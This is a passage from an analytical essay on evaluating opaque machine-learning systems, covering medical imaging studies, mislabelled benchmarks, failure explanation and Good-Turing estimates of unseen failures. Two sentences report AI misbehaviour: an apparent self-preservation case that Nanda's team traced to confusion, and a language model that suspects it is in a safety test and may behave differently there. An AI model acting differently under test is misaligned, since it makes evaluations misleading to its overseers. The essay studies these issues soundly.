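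### The tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade breast cancers by three properties of the cancer cells, using a system that dates from 1928. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) built a program called C-Path that relied on far fewer assumptions about which properties matter. It measured 6,642 properties of each microscope image, including many of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells. They trained a model on images from 248 Dutch patients to predict who would survive for five years, then tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver.

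The Vancouver patients were a demanding test because they were older on average and more of them had advanced disease. Those C-Path rated as high risk died significantly sooner (P = 0.001). Their own pathologists' grades did not significantly predict survival (P = 0.29), even though the pathologists had seen whole slides and C-Path was given only tiny samples.

Three of the 11 features that contributed most reliably to the model came from the stroma. A model that used only these three predicted survival in Vancouver with P = 0.004, compared with P = 0.02 for a model that used the other eight. Beck and colleagues concluded that the stromal features were the stronger predictors. The two p-values are too close to establish that, but they support the more important claim that the stroma contains information the usual grading system does not use.

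People could partly understand the three features afterwards. One is high when the stroma and the cancer cells form large separate areas, as in a healthy breast. Another falls when the stroma contains dark spots such as inflammatory cells, which earlier research had linked to worse outcomes. The third depends on how spindle-shaped and round nuclei border one another. Beck and colleagues did not know why it predicted survival, but its success in Vancouver was still evidence that it did.

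All of these features came close to failing the Vancouver test. C-Path has to tell stroma from cancer cells before it can measure the stroma, and it learned to do this from 107 Dutch images and 51 from Vancouver. The survival test excluded the 42 patients whose Vancouver images were used for this training. When Beck and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the Dutch images for this training, the model's predictions of survival in Vancouver were no longer statistically significant.

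That result probably meant that the program could no longer reliably find the stroma in slides prepared by another laboratory, although on its own it could have suggested that the features were quirks of the Dutch images. The Vancouver images had taught the program to tell tissues apart but not which patients would die, so they could not have given it the answers. When a feature fails at a new site, it may not predict anything there, or the model may only be failing to detect it. Beck and colleagues estimated that a pathologist could label enough local images to adjust the first step in about an hour, which is worth doing to avoid wrongly rejecting a feature.

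Small samples created another difficulty. For 190 Vancouver patients, the model rated two images of the same tumour separately. The ratings agreed 69% of the time, but about 66% agreement would be expected by chance, since the model rated 22% of patients as high risk. The underlying scores were only weakly correlated (0.27). The model predicted survival well for patients with several images, but not for those with one. A hospital that tested it with one image per patient could easily have missed a real signal.

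*Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (2026) also finds that changes in the stroma are a marker of cancer that spreads, whatever the tumour's molecular type. Fifteen years after C-Path, the paper still calls for studies that follow new patients.

### Pain in knee X-rays

In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients do, even when doctors grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the standard grade, which British doctors developed decades ago, may miss some of the damage. A team of computer scientists and economists tested this by training a network to predict the pain that patients reported. A network trained to predict the doctors' grades would have missed any damage that the doctors missed.

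The team trained the network on about 25,000 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. According to slides from the National Academies, adjusting for the standard grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%. The slides conclude that if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee.

This conclusion needs more support, because knee X-rays predict other things too. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on images from the same national study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the models had found no hidden truth about beer or beans in people's knees. The networks had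 probably picked up facts that correlate with diet. A member of the team told Healthcare in Europe that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

The pain study included checks for some of this. Its network's score still predicted pain after adjustments for the clinic, the date, and the patient's age, sex and weight, although the relationship became about 18% weaker. On average, networks trained on four of the study's five sites and tested on the fifth explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and reduced the racial gap by 31%, compared with 7%. But all five sites belonged to one study, so they may have shared some practices.

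The network could also have detected traces of race, and a score that partly measures race would reduce the racial gap even if the knees did not differ. Race cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial group. But a network trained without any Black patients reduced the gap only 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did, while networks trained on the same number of patients, drawn from all groups, reduced it about 4.9 times as much. The team took this as evidence that diverse data help a network find damage that matters to Black patients, but we would expect the same result if the networks trained on all groups had learned to use race.

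Nobody knows exactly which features the network used. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary knee X-rays to infer cartilage damage that doctors normally assess with MRI. The pain network may have detected similar damage, but it probably used other features too, because its score predicted pain better than the MRI grades did among patients who had both kinds of image.

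The uncertainty matters because the score could affect treatment. If doctors used it instead of the standard grade to decide who might need knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether those patients would benefit from an operation. Finding out would require comparing patients' outcomes when doctors use the score and when they do not.

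### Radiologists with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors use the model. Quirks of machines or hospitals then affect both groups about equally, and researchers can compare how patients in each group fare.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for cancer. The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it does not show how well the AI would have done alone.

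| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last. There were 12% fewer of them with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it achieved that.

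The first row of the table could overstate the benefit of AI. Based on the figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, but AI reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and longer follow-up would be needed to tell.

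The trial also does not show whether the AI used any unfamiliar features. It may have noticed ordinary signs that busy radiologists overlook, or helped by sending the right mammograms to a second reader. A clinic deciding whether to adopt the system does not need to know how the AI helped, as long as its patients, machines and software version resemble those in the trial. If any of these changes, the benefit could change too, and the trial provides no explanation that would help predict how.

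Trials are also slow, and they expose patients to any fault that earlier tests have missed. A randomised trial of the pneumonia model would have shown that patients with asthma should not go home, but perhaps only after some had died. That is a good reason to look for such faults in the records first.

### Outputs that anyone can check

Sometimes people can check an answer without trusting its source. If a model flags a mammogram, a doctor can take a tissue sample, and the result does not depend on which features the model used. But doctors don't take samples from women whose mammograms look normal, so this check does not reveal the cancers that the model misses.

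Mathematical proofs allow a much more complete check. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain quantities are to calculate. For a table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. They look similar, but the determinant is far easier to calculate for large tables. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can stay within such a limit for the permanent.

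The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the theorem, as written for Lean, mean what mathematicians intend. That takes some expertise, but much less than following the whole proof. Once they have confirmed this, it doesn't matter how the models found the argument, or whether they used ideas that no mathematician would recognise.

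A model that writes a valid proof may still be unreliable. It could produce a bad argument next, and Lean would reject it. People are trusting the checker, so they can safely use a model that is often wrong, provided they check everything it produces.

Most decisions that worry hospitals and banks have no such checker. Doctors have to wait five years to see whether a prediction of five-year survival was right, and by then treatment may have changed the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. People therefore have to judge the model by its record on other cases, and philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough.

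### Whether reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy should take priority over explanation where nobody understands the underlying causes well. He argues, as summarised in Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they worked, and that patients suffer if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. On this view, a hospital should accept cluster A if it has been tested well enough, even if nobody ever learns what A is.

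Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related position called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. In their view, reliability depends on test scores, on how people built and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts have good reason to think that faces do not indicate criminality.

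This stricter definition would help exclude models like the COVID-19 networks, which looked accurate until someone tested them elsewhere. But it also makes reliability depend partly on experts' expectations, which could bring back the original worry. An oncologist might say that medical knowledge gives no reason to think cluster A indicates cancer. To avoid wrongly rejecting A on those grounds, reliabilists need to distinguish evidence against a feature from a lack of evidence for it. There is evidence against judging criminality from faces, whereas nobody has studied A.

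Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that our understanding is usually limited by a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. C-Path's measure of dark spots in the stroma had such a link, because earlier research had connected inflammation with worse outcomes. Its measure of how nuclei border one another was supported only by its predictive record. Sullivan's subject is what people can learn from a model, so a hospital could accept the argument and still use a well-tested model without learning anything from it.

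Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), considers features that predict well but are artefacts, meaning that they arise from the way a system processes its data. An approaching ambulance's siren sounds higher to a bystander than to the driver because it is moving towards the bystander, although the siren itself has not changed. The bystander can still use the higher pitch to tell that the ambulance is coming. A feature inside a network could likewise be an artefact and still be useful, as long as people know when it stops working. Tests at new sites can show where a feature has worked so far, but predicting where it will fail takes some understanding of its cause.

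Buijsman objects that even people who care only about results should consider more than a model's accuracy, because people usually make the final decision. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, recruiters made worse choices with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

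These results are a good reason to test people and models together, as the Swedish trial did, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, which have often done little to help people decide when to follow a model. Buijsman accepts that current explanations often fall short, and proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role in which people can still justify the final decision without referring to the system's output. That would work for a radiologist who looks where the AI points and then sees a tumour, but not for cluster A, because the doctor cannot see what makes it different and would have no independent reason to give.

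Other critics think people are entitled to reasons however good the results are. A patient may need reasons to challenge a decision or to take part in making it. Defenders of opaque systems reply that doctors' reasons are often unreliable too. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and sincerely explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

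In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies that giving a reason often changes how a person behaves afterwards. A doctor who tells colleagues that a patient needs a biopsy because a lump has irregular edges will feel some pressure to treat the next such lump the same way. The reason may describe poorly what first caused the decision, but it makes later decisions easier to predict. An explainer such as LIME has no comparable influence on the model it describes.

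Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason, which seems right. A model that nobody updates has a different advantage, because it will treat the same image the same way next year, whereas a doctor may forget or change their mind. That consistency makes tests of the model more informative about similar cases. It helps less with an unusual patient, for whom a doctor could at least say whether the usual reason still applied.

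## What can be learned from explaining a system's failures

People can investigate the mistakes in a model's record individually. Neel Nanda's team did so with the model that had seemed to be acting to preserve itself but was only confused. Anyone who has explained many failures this way will probably feel more confident in their judgement of the system. Whether they should depends on whether they want to draw a conclusion about the explainer or about the system, since understood failures could support either.

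### Two arguments from understood failures

The argument about the explainer is meant to show that it does not turn people against better systems:

1. An explainer has led people to suspect some of the features that a system uses.
2. When people investigated these features, every one turned out to be a mistake they could recognise.
3. If the explainer often cast suspicion on features that were better than people's own, some of the suspected features would have turned out to be good.
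4. The explainer is therefore probably not leading people to reject a better system.

Chockler's slides *Causes and Explanations in Practical Applications* include an example of a classifier that labels a photograph "cowboy hat". The label seems right until an explainer shows which part of the photograph produced it. People can understand the classifier's mistake without a new concept. The same is true of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

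The argument about the system is more ambitious:

1. People have examined the failures that a system has had so far.
2. They understand what caused each failure, and they know when that cause is present.
3. If the system had other serious faults, some of these failures would probably have come from them.
4. The system is therefore probably sound wherever the known causes are absent.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument about the explainer, because the people who decide what counts as a mistake may be unable to recognise a good feature. The doctor, for example, would count the use of cluster A as a recognisable mistake. The argument about the system depends heavily on how many failures people have seen and where they looked. It also depends on whether they are right about the causes.

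### Why failures are easier to judge

When a model gives a correct answer for a strange reason, the strangeness is the only evidence against the model. For example, the doctor objected to A even though the model had correctly flagged the cell. But if later tests show that a flagged cell was healthy, the model was wrong, however its explanation looks. The doctor can then ask what went wrong without first settling whether the model's reasons are better than the doctor's own.

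But an error does not show that the feature behind it is bad. On the thought experiment's figures, a model that relies on A alone would correctly flag 990 of 1,000 cancerous cells and wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 healthy ones. All ten false positives contain A. A doctor who studied only those ten cells might conclude that A causes errors and ask for a model that uses B, which would wrongly flag 12 healthy cells.

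To avoid this, people have to look at the successes too. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) use two measures to decide whether a pattern in a model's errors is worth telling people about. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that do. In the example, the model makes 20 errors, including the ten cancers it misses, so the pattern "contains A" has a coverage of 50%. Its error ratio is only 10/990, or about 0.01. Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which means that the model is wrong in at least a third of the cases that fit the pattern.

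### Failures that nobody can explain

Some failures are much easier to explain than others, and people may set the hard ones aside. If a team explains 70 out of 100 failures and writes up only those 70, every failure in the write-up will have an understood cause. Any failures that involve unfamiliar features are more likely to be among the other 30. This selection undermines both arguments because it removes the cases that could have counted against them.

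Finding patterns in a system's failures can still leave most of its errors unexplained. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, and looked for skills on which language models often failed. For GPT-4o, only one skill met their threshold for frequent failure, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills did, and together they accounted for 37.6%. The other errors may still be explainable, since the required skill is only one way to sort problems.

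One reply is that investigators can choose which failures to examine before they know which are easy to explain, and then report how many they could not explain. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated procedure that labels such cases. A group of failures stays unresolved if no description fits all of them while excluding similar failures outside the group. An explanation counts as unverified if the procedure has tested it on fewer than three new tasks.

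This presents the evidence more honestly, but may also weaken it. If 30 out of 100 failures are unexplained, the second premise of the argument about the system is false, and its defender has to make a weaker claim. The defender could add that the 30 probably have ordinary causes, such as blurred photographs. That may well be true, but it is a further hypothesis that someone would have to test.

### When the official answer is wrong

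An apparent error shows that a system was wrong only if the answer used to grade it was right. People supply most of those answers. If the system is better than those people, some of its apparent errors will be correct answers.

This problem grows as systems improve. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases in a test have the wrong official answer, and a system answers those 20 correctly.

| Accuracy on the other 980 cases | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share of apparent errors that are not errors |
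|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

Anyone who explained the failures of the best of these systems would mostly be inventing causes for correct answers.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked how many of a strong classifier's apparent mistakes on ImageNet were real. They used 20,000 photographs for which earlier researchers had listed several acceptable answers where necessary. The classifier still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all and decided that in 298 cases the classifier was right, the answer was unclear or the official label was at fault, which left 378 mistakes. On a subset of 1,000 photographs that people had also classified, the classifier scored 97.8% with the corrected answers, compared with 97.4% for the best person.

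In one photograph, the classifier labeled a yellow car "taxi", although the car had no other obvious sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis, and found the same car model with the same number plate design. The classifier was right, but it may only have associated yellow cars with taxis.

The panel rated about 41% of the mistakes that remained after the review as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories. When the researchers reviewed a second classifier, 92 of its 198 previously unseen answers were correct or had a problem with the label, so one round of corrections had not been enough.

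Mislabelled cases are especially common among the failures that all systems share. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had relabelled. All 66 failed on 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. These figures imply that all the classifiers were marked wrong on about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs but on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the shared failures were the kind one would hope to find, correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no classifier could name.

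Newer tests for language models have the same problem, even when experts write them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine the 250 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its official answer in 143 cases, the grading in 95 and the model in only 12. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the official answer was √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no marks. The 143 cases should not all be counted as successes, because the model's answer may also have been wrong.

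OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar review of 138 programming problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their descriptions or in the tests that marked the solutions. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

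Reviewing only the failures creates its own bias, because some apparent successes are also wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed a photograph whose label was wrong if every classifier gave the same wrong answer. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from pictures that an earlier model could not classify. When Guo accepted the relabellers' answers as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the relabellers' answers, its accuracy on the pictures that contained an ImageNet object rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right.

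A model can also match a faulty answer because it has seen that answer before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one reward model agreed with 78% of the official answers the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Someone who trusted the official answers would have thought this model was the best of the group.

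One reply to the objection is that people can check the official answers before they explain any errors, as these reviewers did. This works as long as people can recognise a right answer once they see it, which is often easier than finding it, and nobody on the panel had to spot the taxi unaided. Checking works less well for the doctor. Suppose a pathologist labels a cell healthy and the model flags it because of A. Other pathologists would see the same harmless-looking cluster and agree with their colleague. To find out whether the label was right, the hospital would need evidence that does not depend on visual judgement, such as whether the patient developed cancer.

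### From an error to a tested cause

Once people have confirmed that the errors are real, they can sort them into failure types, which are groups of errors that share one cause. They propose a cause for each group, change only that, and see whether the output changes. Then they use the proposed cause to predict errors on new cases. These two tests matter most because people devise an explanation to fit the errors they have already seen, and a false explanation can easily fit those errors.

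Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 remaining mistakes by category. About 78% involved confusing an object with something similar, 14% involved misleading surroundings or other spurious cues, and 8% involved an unusual example of its kind. These categories describe the errors more than they explain them, because knowing that a classifier confused two similar breeds of dog doesn't tell us which features it used. The researchers also found no consistent pattern in which classes the classifier confused, and most confused pairs came up only once or twice.

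Researchers came closer to finding the cause of a mistake when they looked up the training photographs most similar to the misclassified one. The classifier had mistaken a hammer for a shovel, and the ten most similar photographs all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The hammer's position and surroundings probably caused the error. A direct test would be to photograph the same hammer on a workbench and see whether the classifier labels it correctly.

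When a system makes thousands of errors, people need help finding groups among them. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this called Barlow. It describes each image using features from a second network, whose adversarial training makes those features easier for people to interpret. For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the model under study will fail. It then fits a decision tree, at most three questions deep, that separates groups of images with many errors from groups with few.

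For photographs of purses, the most important question was whether a feature that seemed to respond to buckles was strong or weak. The published rates imply these figures for every 1,000 photographs:

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature weak | 473 | 198 | 42% |
| Buckle feature strong | 527 | 111 | 21% |

Singla and colleagues call the buckle an overemphasised feature, because buckles belong on purses but the model relies on them too much. They contrast this with spurious features, such as food in photographs of plates. Barlow does not distinguish between the two kinds, so people still have to judge which kind a feature is.

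The table also does not show that the missing buckle causes the errors. Purses without buckles may be softer, or photographers may shoot them differently, and Singla and colleagues say their analysis finds only correlations. To test whether the buckle matters, someone could edit it out of photographs the model gets right and add one to photographs it gets wrong. If the answers changed as expected, and much more than they did after edits of the same size elsewhere in the photographs, the explanation would be much stronger. The last step would be to collect new photographs of purses without buckles and check whether the model does badly on them.

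### Automatic diagnosis of language models

Since 2021, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, often using other language models to write the explanations. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) produced a general classification of errors from 83 models and 35 datasets. They point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from bad formatting, a calculation slip or a fault in the data rather than weak reasoning. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes how to make explanations more specific by pairing failures at the edge of a group with the most similar cases that the model got right. Any difference between the two cases in a pair is a good candidate for the cause of the failure.

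*TRUE* (2026) proposes adding the suspected cause of failure to problems that a model solved and removing it from problems that the model failed. The method recomputes the correct answer if the change affects it. This tests whether the model fails when the cause is present and succeeds when it is absent.

Huang and colleagues study agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. In their example, an agent calculates a total but stops without saving the report the user asked for. The proposed cause is that when a task also requires a file, the agent treats the calculation as the end of the job. Their program builds new tasks that still require a file but differ in other ways, such as using a database query instead of a spreadsheet, and runs the same agent on them. It needs at least three such tasks to reach a verdict. If the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the program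 attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If the error never recurs, the program classifies it as specific to the original task. Anything in between counts as weak evidence.

The program collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, and wrote 536 descriptions of failure types. The descriptions usually match the failures they cover. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that did not apply.

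The test of recurrence improves on explaining each failure once, but it is fairly easy to pass because a task counts if the error appears in any attempt at it. Suppose the agent gets three attempts at each of three tasks, and forgets to finish a third of the time whatever the task is. The probability that it forgets at least once in a given task is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, and the probability that this happens in at least two of the three tasks is about 79%. The program would correctly report that the error recurs, but it would have no evidence that the need to deliver a file contributed to the error, because every task kept that requirement. Running the agent on tasks without the requirement would provide that evidence.

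### How often people's explanations are right

In many of these systems, a person eventually looks at a group of errors and says what they have in common. Singla and colleagues tested whether people could do this with Barlow. All 14 machine learning practitioners in their study could describe the features behind at least one of the two sets of errors they saw, and ten could describe both. One noticed that the model seemed to be detecting hair when it was supposed to recognise seat belts. The researchers did not check whether such descriptions would predict new errors.

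In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five of the objects, including giraffes and broccoli. Two grouping programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the model made many errors. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by picking errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, such as on photographs of broccoli on pizza.

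The researchers then searched for other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Errors picked at random | 35% |
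| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All groups | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, someone who formed ten hypotheses should expect two or three to be wrong, and would not know which. That matters for the argument about the system, because the argument's second premise requires people to be right about every cause.

People also had no easy way to tell their good hypotheses from their bad ones. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs look for errors, so they may pick out the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out many that it got right. The doctor who studied only the ten false positives would be misled about cluster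 A in the same way.

Different people also saw different causes in the same group. All three students who looked at a group agreed on a hypothesis in only 25% of groups, and in 30% each student had a different one. A team could test all the candidates, but a person working alone might never think of the right one. The students were not experts on the subjects of the photographs, but that probably made little difference with subjects like giraffes and broccoli. With tissue samples, expertise would help people recognize familiar causes but might make unfamiliar ones harder to notice.

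A correct hypothesis about a system's errors can be useful even if it covers only some of them. Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people about a model's failure patterns helped them predict whether it would fail on particular questions. The teaching did not make people and the model more accurate when they worked together, possibly because someone can know not to trust a model's algebra and still be unable to do the algebra themselves.

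All of these methods start from errors that somebody has already collected. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in an image classifier to test whether various tools helped people find them. One fault made the classifier tend to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". If none of the collected photographs contained a fork, people could correctly explain every collected error without discovering this fault.

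## From the failures seen to the failures not yet seen

A fault that makes a classifier mistake forks for cicadas may do little harm if people rarely give it photographs of forks. So it matters how often a system in use will receive cases that expose undiscovered faults. People can estimate this from test results if the test cases resemble the ones the system will receive.

### When a test finds no failures

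Suppose a system handles *n* independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. People can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a model that makes no mistakes on 1,500 scans could still fail on one scan in 500.

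The rule also works for a single kind of failure in a system that also fails in other ways. If a model makes other mistakes on 10,000 X-rays but never misses a collapsed lung, it probably misses collapsed lungs on fewer than 0.03% of X-rays. But someone has to name that kind of failure before looking at the results, so the rule gives no direct estimate for failures that nobody has thought of.

### Failure types seen only once

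*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts how I. J. Good and Alan Turing, while trying to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the probability that the next case belongs to an unseen type. If *s* types have each appeared exactly once in *n* cases, that probability is about *s*/*n*.

Suppose a system fails on 200 of 10,000 cases, and people sort the failures into 12 types, three of which occurred only once. The probability that the next case is a failure of a new type is then about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The total failure rate is 2%, so only about one future failure in 67 would be of a new type. Over a million cases, there would still be about 300 failures outside the original 12 types.

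This works because, if we set aside any one of the 10,000 cases, its type still appears among the other 9,999 unless it is one of the three failures seen only once. Each of those three would have surprised someone who had seen all the other cases, so the next case has roughly a 3 in 10,000 chance of being a surprise too.

If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected probability of an unseen type after *n* cases is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected value of *s*/*n* is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software about to go on sale and describes it as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect.

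That description is true only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the mean true value was 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the samples, so a developer who relied on a single estimate would often have been too optimistic.

Three types of failure seen once each are also very little evidence. If rare types turn up independently, the true probability in the example could plausibly be from about 0.006% to 0.09%. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, notes that the general guarantees for this estimator allow errors of around 1/√*n*. With 10,000 cases that is 1%, over 30 times the estimate. If no type had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but a failure that affects one case in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tested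 cases.

### How sorting changes the estimate

The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. Suppose an explainer gives two of the three single failures the same description, although they have different causes. They now look like one type seen twice. Only one type seen once remains, so the estimate falls from 0.03% to 0.01% even though the system hasn't changed.

The estimate depends on how the failures are sorted into types. Putting all 200 into one type called "mistakes" gives an estimate of zero, while treating each as its own type gives 2%, the whole failure rate. Real classifications vary almost as much. Vasudevan and colleagues sorted a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet into three broad categories, each with dozens of members, which would give an estimate of zero. If they had sorted the same mistakes by which two classes the classifier confused, most types would have occurred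 only once or twice, and the estimate would have been much higher.

The best classification for estimating unseen failures would put two failures together only if the same repair would fix both. This is hard when people don't understand the features involved. An explainer that describes an unfamiliar feature using the nearest human concept will tend to merge it with a familiar one. The estimate would then be too low for the failures that people understand least.

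### What can make the estimates wrong

Both estimates assume that the cases are independent, that future cases will resemble them, and that people notice the failures.

Medical images often break the first assumption. Ten thousand images might come from only 100 patients, and if a model tends to succeed or fail on all of a patient's images together, the test has closer to 100 independent cases than 10,000. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, rather than the 0.03% for 10,000 independent cases.

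The second assumption fails when there is a distribution shift, such as a move to a hospital with different machines, or when testers choose cases differently from users. *STADS* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate for fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. If the inputs have exposed no errors, the estimate puts an upper limit on the probability that the next one will. But Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this limit applies to the generator's inputs, not to what people do with the software. Ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a language model sometimes suspected it was in a safety test. If such a model behaves differently as a result, its failures in testing are less representative of its failures in use.

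People can also miss failures. If they catch only one in ten, finding none in 10,000 cases suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%, rather than 0.03%. And if nobody can recognise a certain kind of failure, checking more cases won't reveal how common it is. For example, a pathologist who thinks a cell is healthy will not record a failure when the model agrees, even if the cell is cancerous.

Repairs are a further problem because they change the system that people tested. Suppose a program crashes for 5% of users when they sign in, and a second fault on the next screen would affect all of those users. Nobody has reported the second fault because the crash stops those users from reaching it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that their estimate applies only to the software in its current state, and they note correctly that a hidden fault cannot affect more users than the fault that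 hides it. But once engineers fix the crash, the second fault will affect all 5%, however small the Good–Turing estimate was.

### Failures too rare to test for

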